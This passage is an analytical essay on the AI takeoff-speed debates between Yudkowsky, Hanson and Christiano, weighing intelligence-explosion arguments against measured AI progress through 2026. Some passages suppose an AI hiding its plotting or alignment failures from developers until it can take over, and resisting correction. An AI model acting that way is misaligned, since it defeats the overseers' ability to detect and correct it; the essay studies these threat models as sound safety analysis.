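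Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a blogger's account of the later debates, gives a similar illustration in which an AI's effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. The year it rises from 5 to 15 yields a paper in a minor journal, while the year it rises from 66 to 200 transforms society. At that rate, the AI needs about six years to get from 0.1 to 70, but only nine months to get from 70 to 160.

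The illustration depends on its unit. IQ scores rank people against one another, so it isn't clear what tripling an IQ would mean. The argument needs a measure on which AI improves steadily and the human range is short, and we can't get one from the anatomy of the brain. A gap can also be small on such a measure and still take a long time to close. An Olympic sprinter beats a good school runner by perhaps two seconds over 100 metres. That gap is tiny compared with a tortoise's time, but few school runners ever close it. Developers don't improve AI the way athletes train, so the comparison doesn't show that AI will be slow either. Researchers can measure how long AI takes to cross the human range on particular tasks. Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who founded ARC, predicted in 2021 that AI would often cross it slowly.

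### Whether abilities jump at a threshold

In an online conversation recorded by Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky also used the comparison with chimpanzees as evidence for a threshold. He argued that chimpanzees are of little use for technical work because they aren't general. Natural selection had favoured human ancestors who could chip handaxes, carry water and outwit each other. The resulting brain could also master the physics, chemistry and metallurgy needed for a nuclear power plant, though no ancestor had faced those problems. He concluded that some fairly small change in design must make a brain capable in many fields at once, and that AI developers might find it too.

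Christiano had answered this argument in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. Evolution did not select for skill at engineering or science. A trivial change might have made chimpanzees much better at technology, but selection would not have favored it unless it also helped them have more offspring. AI developers want useful systems, so they will look for such changes and make them early. Astral Codex Ten compares evolution to a company that designs brilliant products for years without a sales department. When the company opens one, its sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight, but only because management had neglected something obvious.

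This is a strong reply, because we can no longer infer from the leap from ape to human that a competitive industry will make a similar leap. Yudkowsky granted that developers aim for generality and that progress might look different as a result. But he insisted that the human case still proves that the space of possible designs contains one that generalizes extremely widely. That seems right, but it doesn't mean developers will find such a design all at once.

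The two sides also disagreed about what had changed between apes and people. Chimpanzees have roughly four times as many neurons as rhesus monkeys, without dramatic results, and humans have roughly four times as many as chimpanzees. In 2013 Yudkowsky attributed most of the difference between chimpanzees and humans to better algorithms. He reasoned that natural selection can easily change brain size, so if a bigger ape brain had been enough, humans would have evolved much faster.

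By 2021 Yudkowsky seemed less committed to the idea of a compact core. In a conversation with him and Christiano, Ajeya Cotra said he now seemed more open to brain size as the explanation for human intelligence. She argued that if size was what mattered, he should also be more open to developers reaching general AI by steadily enlarging their existing systems. Yudkowsky replied that the Wright brothers' aeroplane didn't need a new kind of steel to be the first one that flew. His reply is consistent with a threshold but weakens its link to a compact core, because if larger quantities of familiar ingredients can take a system past the threshold, a jump in ability is no evidence of a newly discovered core.

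Carl Shulman, who had also contributed to the 2008 debate, made a related point in the same conversation. He expected AI to speed up AI research and progress to accelerate wildly, but he saw no reason to expect that somebody would also find an algorithm with a massive, unprecedented advantage just as this was happening. He called that a "separate, additional miracle", because such large leaps are very rare in the history of computing. Yudkowsky thought that history had little bearing. But arguments that AI will speed up research don't show that a leap will come first, so the burden of proof is on whoever predicts one.

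### Returns on self-improvement

I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion requires clever machines to build cleverer ones, but it doesn't specify how much cleverer each will be or how long each will take to build. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to turn this into a question about returns on investment, asking how much extra ability a mind gains when it spends its effort on improving minds.

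He introduced the question with the example of the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Its behaviour depended on the multiplication factor, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces by splitting atoms. Below 1, the reaction dies out, and above 1, it grows. Fermi's team reached 1.0006. The neutron level then doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, increasing about 16,000-fold.

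The reaction was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons arrive late. If the prompt neutrons alone had given a factor of 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second, and fourteen doublings would have taken less than a second and a half. Yudkowsky said he was not arguing by analogy, but the reactor shows that a small change near a threshold can make an enormous difference. It also shows that the delay between rounds matters as much as the gain from each, and an AI that can improve its own code doesn't have to wait for a new chip factory.

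His evidence that the returns are high came from human evolution. He argued as follows:

1. Natural selection did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Gains in intelligence therefore did not become drastically harder to find.
2. Natural selection is a slow and blind search, and it worked on our ancestors from outside at a fairly steady pace.
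3. An AI that improves itself replaces this steady pressure with its own ability, which grows with each success.
4. If steady effort produced steady gains, growing effort should produce accelerating ones.

He expected any self-improving system either to get stuck without outside help, as all AI programs of the time did, or to break through into rapid growth.

The evolutionary evidence is thin. Yudkowsky called his own summary of it incredibly oversimplified, and he thought selection for intelligence had probably grown stronger over the period. If so, steady gains came from increasing selection pressure, which points to diminishing returns. The argument also assumes that the improvements available to natural selection are a fair guide to those available to engineers, though Yudkowsky acknowledged that the two almost certainly differ.

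A simple equation shows how much depends on the returns. It is only an illustration, and nobody has measured these numbers. Let *I* be a system's intelligence, starting at 1, and suppose that it grows according to

dI/dt = c·I^k.

Here *c* sets the initial speed, and *k* sets how strongly intelligence speeds up its own growth. (This *k* is an exponent, unlike the reactor's multiplication factor.) With *c* = 0.5 a year, the results are:

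| Time | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 year | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 1.5 years | 1.89 | 2.12 | 4 |
| 1.9 years | 2.18 | 2.59 | 20 |
| 2 years | 2.25 | 2.72 | no finite value |

When *k* is 2, the first doubling takes twelve months, the next six, the next three, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into two years. No real machine becomes infinitely intelligent, so the equation must stop applying at some point. The system might run out of chips or have to wait for experiments, but by then it could be far beyond human ability.

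The curve for *k* = 2 has no jumps but still ends in an explosion, and it gives little early warning. After a year, the three systems have intelligence levels of 1.56, 1.65 and 2, and someone with only a rough measure of intelligence might not be able to tell which one is about to explode.

Two opposing effects determine *k*. Cleverer researchers work faster, but they have already made the easy discoveries. If the percentage growth rate rises with I^a because of the first effect and falls with I^b because of the second, then k = 1 + a − b, and growth is explosive only if *a* is greater than *b*. Astral Codex Ten cites research suggesting that science usually needs an exponentially growing number of researchers to keep making discoveries at a constant rate, which implies that *b* is substantial. AI might overcome this, because developers can copy a capable program thousands of times, but not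 a scientist. Nobody in these debates had a reliable estimate of *a* or *b*.

Yudkowsky's 2013 paper also covered more than the usual picture of one brilliant insight in one program. He thought self-improvement might start with a breakthrough by researchers, or with a mixture of systems that modify themselves. It might also start without a newly discovered core, if somebody rich applied an unprecedented amount of computing power to algorithms that "don't entirely fail to scale".

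### Hanson's case for many small improvements

Hanson opened the 2008 debate with an imaginary company called UberTool, which finds a set of tools that help improve each other and refines them in secret until it can take over the world economy. He asked what would convince an investor that this could work, and then gave the closest real case he knew. In the 1960s, Douglas Engelbart understood that computers could help people build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the team never became dominant, and it broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s.

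Hanson's explanation was that useful tools depend on thousands of small insights, usually from a large community of builders and users, so a few key ideas are not enough even when they are right. Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was too weak. Better software helped the team write and communicate, but it couldn't redesign their brains, whereas an AI could rewrite the system that does its thinking. That difference is real, but Engelbart's team still shows that a closed loop of improvement can look powerful and contribute little, because most of what the team needed came from outside the loop.

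Hanson made the same objection to Yudkowsky's mathematics. In a real economy, dozens of factors affect each other, usually producing steady exponential growth with a rare shift to a faster rate. Anyone who picks two factors that speed each other up and ignores the rest can derive growth to infinity. The equation above has this weakness because it combines everything that affects progress into a single number.

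Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how extreme the prediction was. Hanson thought Yudkowsky expected growth of more than twenty orders of magnitude within about a week, which he put at sixty doublings, or one every 2.8 hours. Yudkowsky said that this misrepresented him. He expected it to take some years to bring an AI to the critical point, and then an improvement of two to six orders of magnitude before it could develop nanotechnology. He also wrote that his argument would still hold if the explosion took two years. However, two years would give other people much more time to copy the leader or stop it.

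In the 2011 rematch, Yudkowsky described the scenario as "a brain in a box in a basement", in which a small team combines its own new insights with published ones and builds a seed AI. Hanson compared this to Captain Nemo, who invents a submarine and undersea cities with a handful of companions. Hanson agreed that it could happen and that somebody should work on it, but he thought the chance was small.

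Hanson looked at three earlier transitions to judge how much the first group to make such a transition would gain. Early humans replaced their rivals almost completely. Farming spread through a more even mix of farmers taking over new land and neighbours copying them. The Industrial Revolution gave Edinburgh and northern Europe an advantage, but they still needed the rest of the world to trade with. Hanson thought the winner's share had fallen because information leaked more easily and people increasingly used shared standards. Yudkowsky replied that AI projects behaved like separate species, because each wrote most of its own code and borrowed little from the others.

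Even a small lead can become decisive if growth is explosive. Suppose two projects follow the curve for *k* = 2, and one is two months behind. After a year, the leader is about 17% more capable. After 1.9 years it is 2.7 times as capable, and after 1.99 years almost eighteen times. The calculation assumes that the projects never share or steal ideas, hire each other's staff or buy each other's products. Hanson objects to these assumptions. The claim of a decisive lead therefore depends on both the returns to self-improvement and how well a company can keep its secrets.

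### Christiano's worse versions

Hanson expected the first human-level machines to be computer copies of scanned brains, and the debate moved on when machine learning advanced much faster than brain scanning. Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* then became the standard case for gradual change. He defined a slow takeoff by the growth of the world economy:

> There will be a four-year period in which world output doubles before the first one-year period in which it doubles.

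Christiano's definition of a "slow" takeoff, paraphrased, is that world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. World output currently doubles about every 25 years, or grows roughly 3% a year. A four-year doubling means about 19% a year, and a one-year doubling means 100%, so even his "slow" takeoff would be far faster than anything in economic history. He expected people to notice the period of very rapid growth before the even more extreme one. He wasn't certain, and according to Astral Codex Ten he gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

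His central argument is that before anyone can build an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody can build a slightly worse one. That AI would still be extremely valuable, so developers who want useful systems will build it. He made the same argument about funding. If a project can raise enough money to build an AI that could take over the world, then half that sum six months earlier could probably have paid for one that merely transformed it. Six months of enormous profits would have made the earlier investment worthwhile.

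In his transcript with Christiano, Yudkowsky's comments on the essay mostly dispute the inference that a "slightly worse" system would be "almost as valuable". He says nobody made a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions, and that chimpanzees have most of the human brain's design but can't get a tenth of the way to the Moon. He also argues that an AI will wait while it can hide only 95% of its plotting and act once it can hide all of it, so a small gain in skill could completely change its behaviour.

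He also rejected the economic definition. He mainly expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until everybody suddenly died. He thought regulation would keep useful AI out of large parts of the economy but wouldn't stop an AI that was about to take over, because it wouldn't ask for permission. A vaccine might take a day to design, but getting permission to sell it takes much longer, so faster design would barely change the total time.

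Part of this disagreement is about what to measure. AI could improve smoothly in the laboratory while regulators kept it off the market, and then overpower everyone before world output had doubled once. Christiano's definition would count that as a fast takeoff, even though capability never jumped. His definition tests whether the public will get an economic warning, which matters a great deal for policy, but it is a poor test of whether intelligence has a compact core.

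Christiano himself described one way a fast takeoff could happen without a new algorithm. If people were unwilling or unable to use AI to speed up AI research, and one day that changed, he thought a sudden takeoff was very likely, because unused ability would have built up in the meantime.

### Where the two sides parted in 2021

When Christiano and Yudkowsky finally argued directly, their positions were closer than "gradual" versus "explosive". Christiano, the leading defender of slow takeoff, also expected AI to take over AI research and progress to run away. He described AI doubling the speed of the whole field, then doubling it again in six months, and again in three, which is the explosive pattern in the *k* = 2 column.

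They disagreed about how fast AI would be improving itself when it overtook human researchers. Christiano argued that AI would take over the research when it was about as fast as people, because being slightly faster would be enough. If people could double AI's abilities in a year, the doubling time under self-improvement should start at about a year and shorten from there. He asked why AI would overtake people only once it could double its abilities in ten seconds.

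Yudkowsky thought the two speeds might never be close enough to compare. He asked when in prehistory human intelligence had been exactly as fast as evolution. He also returned to the example of the nuclear reactor, where multiplication factors of 0.999 and 1.001 are nearly the same, but the reaction dies out at the first and grows without limit at the second. On this view, an AI that is mediocre at improving itself might come only a month, or an hour, before one that is great at it.

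The reactor analogy supports Christiano more than Yudkowsky allowed. Below the threshold, a single neutron still sets off a chain before the reaction dies. At a factor of 0.9 the chain averages 10 neutrons in total, at 0.99 it averages 100, and at 0.999 it averages 1,000. Each time Fermi's team pulled the control rod out a little further, their instruments showed the neutron level rise and settle at a higher value. An AI close to the threshold should likewise produce a large burst of improvements before it gets stuck, and its developers could see that. This warning is more useful if they are approaching the threshold slowly and someone is watching for such bursts.

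They also disagreed about GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI had released in 2020. Yudkowsky thought it was shallow. He believed it had memorized an enormous number of overlapping patterns, which produced a strange imitation of intelligence across many subjects, but still lacked something deeper. Christiano said he did not feel there was a "core of generality" that GPT-3 lacked. He expected systems of its kind to improve gradually until they reached human level and could set off an intelligence explosion themselves. Most of the debate depends on this difference. People had already seen the worse versions that Christiano predicted if GPT-3 had the essential ingredients in a weak form, but if it lacked the core, its steady improvement was little evidence of what would happen when somebody found it.

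Christiano pressed Yudkowsky for predictions but got few. He said that anyone who claims later events as proof must say in advance what they expect. Yudkowsky answered that he was confident about what happens at very high levels of ability, but that the path there was hard to foresee. That may be an honest statement of uncertainty, but it also means that years of gradual progress could never be strong evidence against his view. They did disagree about spending. Christiano expected annual spending on AI research and its hardware to reach something like trillions of dollars before the most extreme changes, whereas Yudkowsky said this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. Months later they agreed on a bet about how soon AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

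In another exchange that autumn, Yudkowsky separated two claims that his critics often treated as one. He was almost sure that a system well above the best human scientists could reach superintelligence, but much less sure that simply enlarging a system would produce a rapid rise in capability before then. He said the two might happen together but were different events. This position is weaker and more plausible than the one he had defended against Hanson.

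### The sharp left turn

In 2022 Nate Soares described the "sharp left turn", a version of this expectation that relies less on self-improvement. He guessed that at some point a team would train an AI whose skills carry over far beyond its training, to physics, bioengineering and human psychology. The AI would not need practice at its most impressive feats, just as people reached the Moon without generations of natural selection for rocket engineering. At about the same time, the good behaviour its developers had trained into it would prove shallow and fail.

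The argument keeps the threshold and drops most of the rest. The AI can be a huge network instead of a small program, and its developers can do all the work of improving it. It doesn't need a long lead over its competitors either, if it can threaten everyone by itself soon after the turn. But Soares needs three further premises:

- **Capability generalizes as a package.** A system that becomes good enough at some kinds of difficult thinking becomes good at most others, including dangerous ones that nobody trained it for.
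- **Alignment does not come with it.** Soares gave much the same reasons as Yudkowsky did in *AGI Ruin*, including the comparison with humans and reproductive fitness.
- **Developers can't repair the damage in time.** Methods that worked on weaker systems stop working during the change, and the AI becomes too capable to correct before anyone finds new ones.

A gradual rise in capability would weaken the last premise most. If skills spread to new fields over several years, alignment should begin to fail while systems are still too weak to resist correction, and developers could study those failures. Soares's defenders can reply that a system might hide its failures once it understood what its developers were looking for, or that developers might fix only the failures they could see and carry on. Both are possible, but the danger would then come from concealment or carelessness, which don't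 depend on a sudden jump in capability.

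## How capability has arrived and what remains of the sudden-jump argument

When Yudkowsky and Hanson debated in 2008, no machine came near human ability in many fields at once. Language models have been in that range for several years, and researchers have measured their progress throughout. This record makes it possible to check the four parts of Yudkowsky's expectation: the compact core, the threshold, the acceleration and the decisive lead.

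### What it took to build language models

Much of the progress in language models followed scaling laws, formulas that relate a network's error to the resources that developers spend on training it. A common version is

L(C) = E + a·C^−b.

C is the training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in the training run. L is the network's average penalty on new text, and E is the part of that penalty that no amount of training removes. Researchers find a and b by fitting the formula to small training runs. If b were 0.05, ten times as much compute would remove about 11% of the removable part of the penalty, and another tenfold increase would remove about 11% of what was left. Developers can therefore estimate how well a large network will predict text before they pay to train it.

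A good programmer can write a basic version of a language model's network and training procedure in a few hundred lines of code, but with little text and compute, that code produces a useless model. Yudkowsky was roughly right that a short learning procedure could produce a very capable system, but it needed far more text and compute than a small project could supply.

Better algorithms helped too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training time needed to match the text prediction of GPT-2, a 2019 model, had fallen by a factor of 700 by 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. It also cites an estimate that algorithms for pretraining improved 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the scale of the leading models. If so, some of the best ideas give their full benefit only to developers who can afford enormous training runs,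 and a team in a basement would have gained much less from them.

The world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, according to Epoch AI figures in World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. At that rate it grows about 35-fold in three years. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the staff of leading developers grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital investment that year, much of it in data centres for AI.

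That last figure is also relevant to the 2021 disagreement about spending. Christiano expected investment in AI to reach hundreds of billions or even trillions of dollars before superintelligence. According to Astral Codex Ten, Yudkowsky was mildly sceptical because he thought regulation would make profitable uses of AI harder to deploy. Spending is now within Christiano's range, which is weak evidence for his view.

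The leading companies are also close together. In early September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first place with 53 points on the index from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Later that month, Xiaomi claimed 46.3 points for a model that anyone can download. So far, no project has had a decisive lead. But Yudkowsky expected that lead to appear once growth became explosive, when even a two-month gap could widen very quickly, and growth hasn't become explosive.

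General AI systems did not come about through a compact core. A small program that reaches human level on little computing power is still possible in principle, but nobody has built one.

### Steady progress on broad measures

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Since then it has risen fairly steadily, by around 14 to 16 points a year.

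METR defines a model's time horizon as the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes and GPT-5 at 214 minutes. The horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. METR later corrected its method, which lowered recent values by up to 20%. More recent estimates from other groups put the doubling time close to four months. At that pace, models would go from tasks that take a working day to those that take a working month in about a year and a half.

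In May 2026 METR reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. It warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because its tasks aren't long enough. The measure therefore can't show whether the best models' horizons have since started to grow explosively or levelled off.

Neither measure shows progress on the scale of days or weeks that Yudkowsky had considered likely. He had also expected AI to spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, but Collier points out that it has spent plenty of time there. GPT-4 could already write better than many adults in 2023. More than three years later, OpenAI says that people still set the company's research priorities.

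The steady progress is less reassuring than it looks, because spending on chips and staff grew exponentially throughout. The trends show how fast AI improves when people keep increasing the inputs, but not what would happen if AI took over the work of improving itself.

### Why one benchmark can jump

Scores on some individual benchmarks have risen much faster than the index. The ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is a set of unfamiliar game-like environments that people can solve. The foundation reported a best score of 0.5% for leading models at launch, 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September. Astra scored 99.9% on the same day with a different harness (the software that connects a model to the test) that included memory-management features designed by OpenAI. A single score can therefore depend heavily on the harness.

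A steady improvement in general ability can produce this kind of leap. Suppose that a model with index value x scores 1 / (1 + e^−((x − d)/2)) on a benchmark of difficulty d. If d is 165 (an invented figure), the scores are:

| Index value | Benchmark score |
|---|---|
| 157 | 2% |
| 161 | 12% |
| 165 | 50% |
| 169 | 88% |

If the index rises at a constant 14 points a year, the benchmark score still goes from 2% to 88% in about ten months. An index that averages many such benchmarks can rise smoothly because some scores start to climb quickly while others level out.

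This problem had already come up in the 2021 debates. According to Astral Codex Ten, Matthew Barnett pointed out that the GPT models had mostly continued an existing trend on Penn Treebank, an old test of text prediction. The pseudonymous writer Gwern replied that no one could have known from the scores alone that a model at 0.80 would be useful when one at 0.90 was largely useless. Yudkowsky complained that gradualists pointed to smooth trends and then promised gradual change in abilities that had no known relation to them. Christiano answered that he was happy to predict gradual change in jobs, revenue or any existing benchmark, and that Yudkowsky should propose a better measure if those were the wrong ones.

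Yudkowsky's complaint is fair when it comes to warnings. Nobody knows where the ability to design a weapon, for example, lies on Epoch's index, and that ability could go from rare to reliable within a year. But he originally claimed that a system would become capable in many fields at once when it acquired the core. No language model has done that, so the threshold claim has failed for these systems. The jumps that do happen also seem to take months. On ARC-AGI-3, one model solved about a third of the test before a later model solved most of it.

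### The olympiad bet

The bet on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students, is the closest thing to a direct test that Christiano and Yudkowsky agreed on. Christiano set out the terms in early 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. They bet on whether an AI built before the contest could win a gold medal in any year from 2022 to 2025, under the time limits and other conditions of the IMO Grand Challenge, a proposed competition. Christiano put the chance below 8% and Yudkowsky above 16%.

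Yudkowsky and Christiano staked credibility, measured in bits, on whether an AI would win gold. Yudkowsky put the chance at 16% and Christiano at 8%. If an AI won, someone who had trusted them equally should then trust Yudkowsky about twice as much as Christiano, which is one bit of credit. If no AI won, Christiano would gain only about an eighth of a bit, because he had given that outcome a 92% chance and Yudkowsky 84%, a ratio of about 1.1.

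Yudkowsky won the bet when both OpenAI and Google reported gold-medal results at the International Math Olympiad in July 2025. Bettors disagreed about details, and Christiano mentioned in a clarification in *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that there was confusion over whether the AI had to exist before the 2025 contest or by the end of that year. According to a comment on his original post, the betting market eventually resolved to yes, with Christiano's confirmation.

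Christiano had said in advance that if he lost the bet, he would raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, because a gold would suggest that engineering effort and social facts limited progress more than gradual scaling did. That change multiplies the odds by 2.3, slightly more than the bet itself called for. But he also thought a gold would be little evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields. Few people had invested in machines that prove theorems, so there was hardly a trend to break.

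I think the second point matters more. The gold medal came surprisingly early, but progress can be much faster than expected and still pass through every level in between. By April 2024, one AI system had solved 27 of 30 olympiad geometry problems, compared with an average of 25.9 for human gold medallists. An AI reached silver-medal standard on the whole contest in July 2024, and gold came a year later. Christiano expected new abilities to arrive this way, with worse versions first. One commenter on the bet noted that people had confused slow timelines with smooth takeoff because Christiano seemed to believe in both. The gold medal was evidence against his timeline but only weak evidence against a smooth takeoff.

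A medal also depends on luck. Christiano had raised his estimate after looking at past contests, because solving four of the six problems is sometimes enough for gold and an AI would get four yearly attempts. In one of those years, most of the problems might happen to suit a machine.

### How far AI speeds up AI research

The early expectation that AI would accelerate progress by doing the work of improving AI is harder to assess. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff first used chatbots to write short pieces of code, which they copied into a text editor, and later used agents that could write entire files. *RSI Is the New AGI*, a news summary of that work, reports that Claude writes 80% of Anthropic's code. The share was below 5% before the company released a preview of its coding agent, and each person now produces eight times as much code. In September 2026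 Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

OpenAI has published similar figures. Willison (2026) reproduces a chart showing that the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. The steepest rise began in July, and he guesses that staff had just gained access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks lasting a few days. According to Help Net Security, people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours.

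These companies are measuring themselves, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much Claude leads. Most of the figures also describe effort or code, which can grow much faster than research progress. Suppose writing code takes a hypothetical 40% of a research project and AI makes it eight times faster. The other work takes as long as before, so the project still takes 65% of the original time and research speeds up only about 1.5-fold. Spending $600 a day on agents shows that researchers find them useful, but it doesn't measure how many discoveries the agents lead to.

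Cunningham and colleagues worked out what these measures would need to show before AI progress could accelerate by itself. Their basic model has three links, each measured by an elasticity, which is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another:

- *s* is the effect of existing algorithms on the rate at which researchers find improvements.
- *p* is the effect of AI capability on that rate.
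- *q* is the effect of better algorithms on AI capability.

With human labour and compute fixed, algorithmic progress accelerates if *s* + *p* × *q* is greater than 1. This sum plays the same role as the exponent *k* in the earlier growth equation. If *s* is 0.4, *p* is 0.5 and *q* is 0.8, the sum is 0.8, and progress gradually slows unless people add more resources. If AI then becomes twice as useful in research, *p* rises to 1 and the sum to 1.2, so progress speeds up without extra resources.

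When the total passes 1, progress can go from slowing slightly to speeding up slightly, leaving out growth in the inputs. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a number that works like the multiplication factor in a nuclear reactor. AI development could become self-amplifying before anyone sees it accelerate, and it could also be very rapid without being self-amplifying. This supports Yudkowsky's view that smooth progress so far is a poor guide to what comes next, but not his expectation of a sudden jump when AI crosses that threshold.

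Cunningham and colleagues used Epoch's index to estimate where AI development stands now. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has added 9% since coding agents appeared. At 14 points a year, research would become about 3.3 times as productive after a year with a 9% gain per point, and about 7 times as productive with a 15% gain. The estimate is well below the threshold, but they see ample evidence that the effect has been growing.

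The 9% estimate relies on reports of how much AI helps engineers, which may not be a good measure of how much it helps research. In a METR (2026) note, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, who co-wrote the paper, call the calculation "very loose" and a first draft. They say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

An acceleration could also stop early, because AI doesn't help equally with every part of the work. Suppose training a model involves two necessary processes that each use 50 units of compute. If AI cuts one of them to a hundredth of that, the total falls from 100 units to 50.5, and further improvements to that process can remove at most another half unit. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind. They also distinguish the narrow skills that improve algorithms from the broad ones that the rest of the economy needs. The narrow skills could improve quickly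 while the broad ones improve at their usual pace.

Several researchers have observed that AI now contributes to advanced research on its own but picks only the low-hanging fruit. Cunningham and Shetty (2026) start from this observation in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*. They compare an AI that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps with an apple harvest. If people would soon have picked the low apples anyway, someone who counts only the robot's apples could easily overestimate how much it adds to the harvest.

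Experiments are another possible bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent 10% of its 2024 research compute on final training runs and 90% on experiments. An AI researcher that thinks a thousand times faster than a person still has to wait for an experiment to finish. If thinking can't replace experiments, a shortage of chips will soon hold back even smarter AI researchers. Whitfill and a colleague tried to measure how far labour can substitute for experimental compute, but the results were inconclusive.

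Money provides another feedback loop, which is missing from Yudkowsky's picture of a machine that rewrites its own code. Developers already spend revenue from their models on chips and data, which they use to build better models that bring in more revenue. This loop is slower than self-improvement inside a single program because it requires building data centres, and it's much easier for outsiders to see.

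I. J. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. Cunningham and colleagues show that it might not, even if AI does all the research, because the difficulty of finding new ideas may grow faster than AI's ability to find them. AI clearly speeds up AI research now, which supports the claim that this feedback loop exists. Whether the loop will become self-sustaining remains untested.

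### A core that language models might lack

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies the safety of AI designed along the lines of the brain, argued in 2025 that language models are the wrong place to look for evidence. He thinks there is a fairly simple core of intelligence, that language models don't have it, and that developers make up for this with huge amounts of compute and engineering. Somebody will eventually discover a different kind of AI that does have it. His case runs as follows:

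1. The human cortex is more or less one learning algorithm repeated across the whole sheet of tissue, and the same brain design can learn to farm, do physics or run a company.
2. Nobody yet understands that algorithm, so at least one very powerful kind of learning remains undiscovered.
3. An AI based on it would need little compute. He guesses that a single gaming graphics card would be enough to train and run a system at human level.
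4. It would also need little further research, perhaps up to 30 person-years, to get from the first impressive results to superintelligence.
5. The change would therefore take two years at most, and possibly much less, even if the AI did nothing to improve itself.

Byrnes gives a good reason why outsiders might get little warning. A language model is impressive early because it imitates human writing, but a brain-like AI would have to work out most things for itself, as AlphaZero did with chess, and would look unimpressive for a long time. With language models already on the market, nobody would take much notice of it until it could do something language models couldn't. By then most of the hard work might be done. The improvement could be gradual to the few people running the experiments and still look sudden to everyone else.

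He also answers Christiano's argument that developers would already have found anything so valuable. People took surprisingly long to put wheels on suitcases, and some mathematical problems stay unsolved for generations even though the proof turns out to be short. He concedes that such cases are rare among technologies with a lot of money at stake.

The weakest steps concern compute and research time. The brain shows that an efficient learning algorithm exists, but not that one will run on a gaming card or that engineers will need only a few person-years to perfect it. Byrnes replies that a slow takeoff needs a specific bottleneck, and that he can't think of one. This is a reasonable challenge, but bottlenecks are hard to name in a technology that nobody has invented. Experience with language models also weighs against these steps, since their basic algorithm is short too and people still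 needed years of engineering and enormous spending to make it useful.

His claim about the limits of language models is easier to test. In 2025 he expected them to remain ordinary productivity tools, like programming software or search engines, and never to become autonomous researchers. Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures from September 2026 already make this look doubtful, although people still supervise the work. He also said that a language model would never found a company without human help and grow it to a billion dollars in annual revenue, and none has so far, according to the evidence here.

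Even if Byrnes is right about a better algorithm, language models might discover it. He replies that he would worry about the new kind of AI whoever invented it. But if language models did discover it, developers and governments would already be using very capable models for research and defence, and a single small project would find it much harder to overpower everyone.

The defence therefore preserves the compact core only as an untested claim about a future technology. It also weakens a common argument about timing. Many people expect superintelligence soon because language models have improved so quickly, but someone who thinks language models are a dead end can't use that progress as a reason to expect the next kind of AI soon, and needs a separate argument.

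### Whether the danger needs a sharp break

MIRI's defenders can also give up the claim of a sudden jump and keep their conclusion. In her review of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, Collier argued that the book depends on a fast takeoff but hardly defends one. The book says that humanity gets only one chance to align a superintelligence. Collier replied that people will get more than one if progress is continuous, even if it is fairly fast.

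Max Harms of MIRI disagreed in *Contra Collier on IABIED*. He thinks an intelligence explosion is fairly likely but says the argument doesn't need one. The book's takeover story deliberately features an AI that can't improve itself very much until it has already won. He also distinguishes continuous progress from slow progress. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario for the next few years, extended existing trends and still arrived at an intelligence explosion.

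Harms supports the claim about one chance with the example of an asteroid heading for Earth. People's experience launching spacecraft would help them deflect it, but they would still have only one attempt, because a failure would kill everyone. Similarly, practice on weaker AI is useful, but it isn't experience with an AI that can take over the world.

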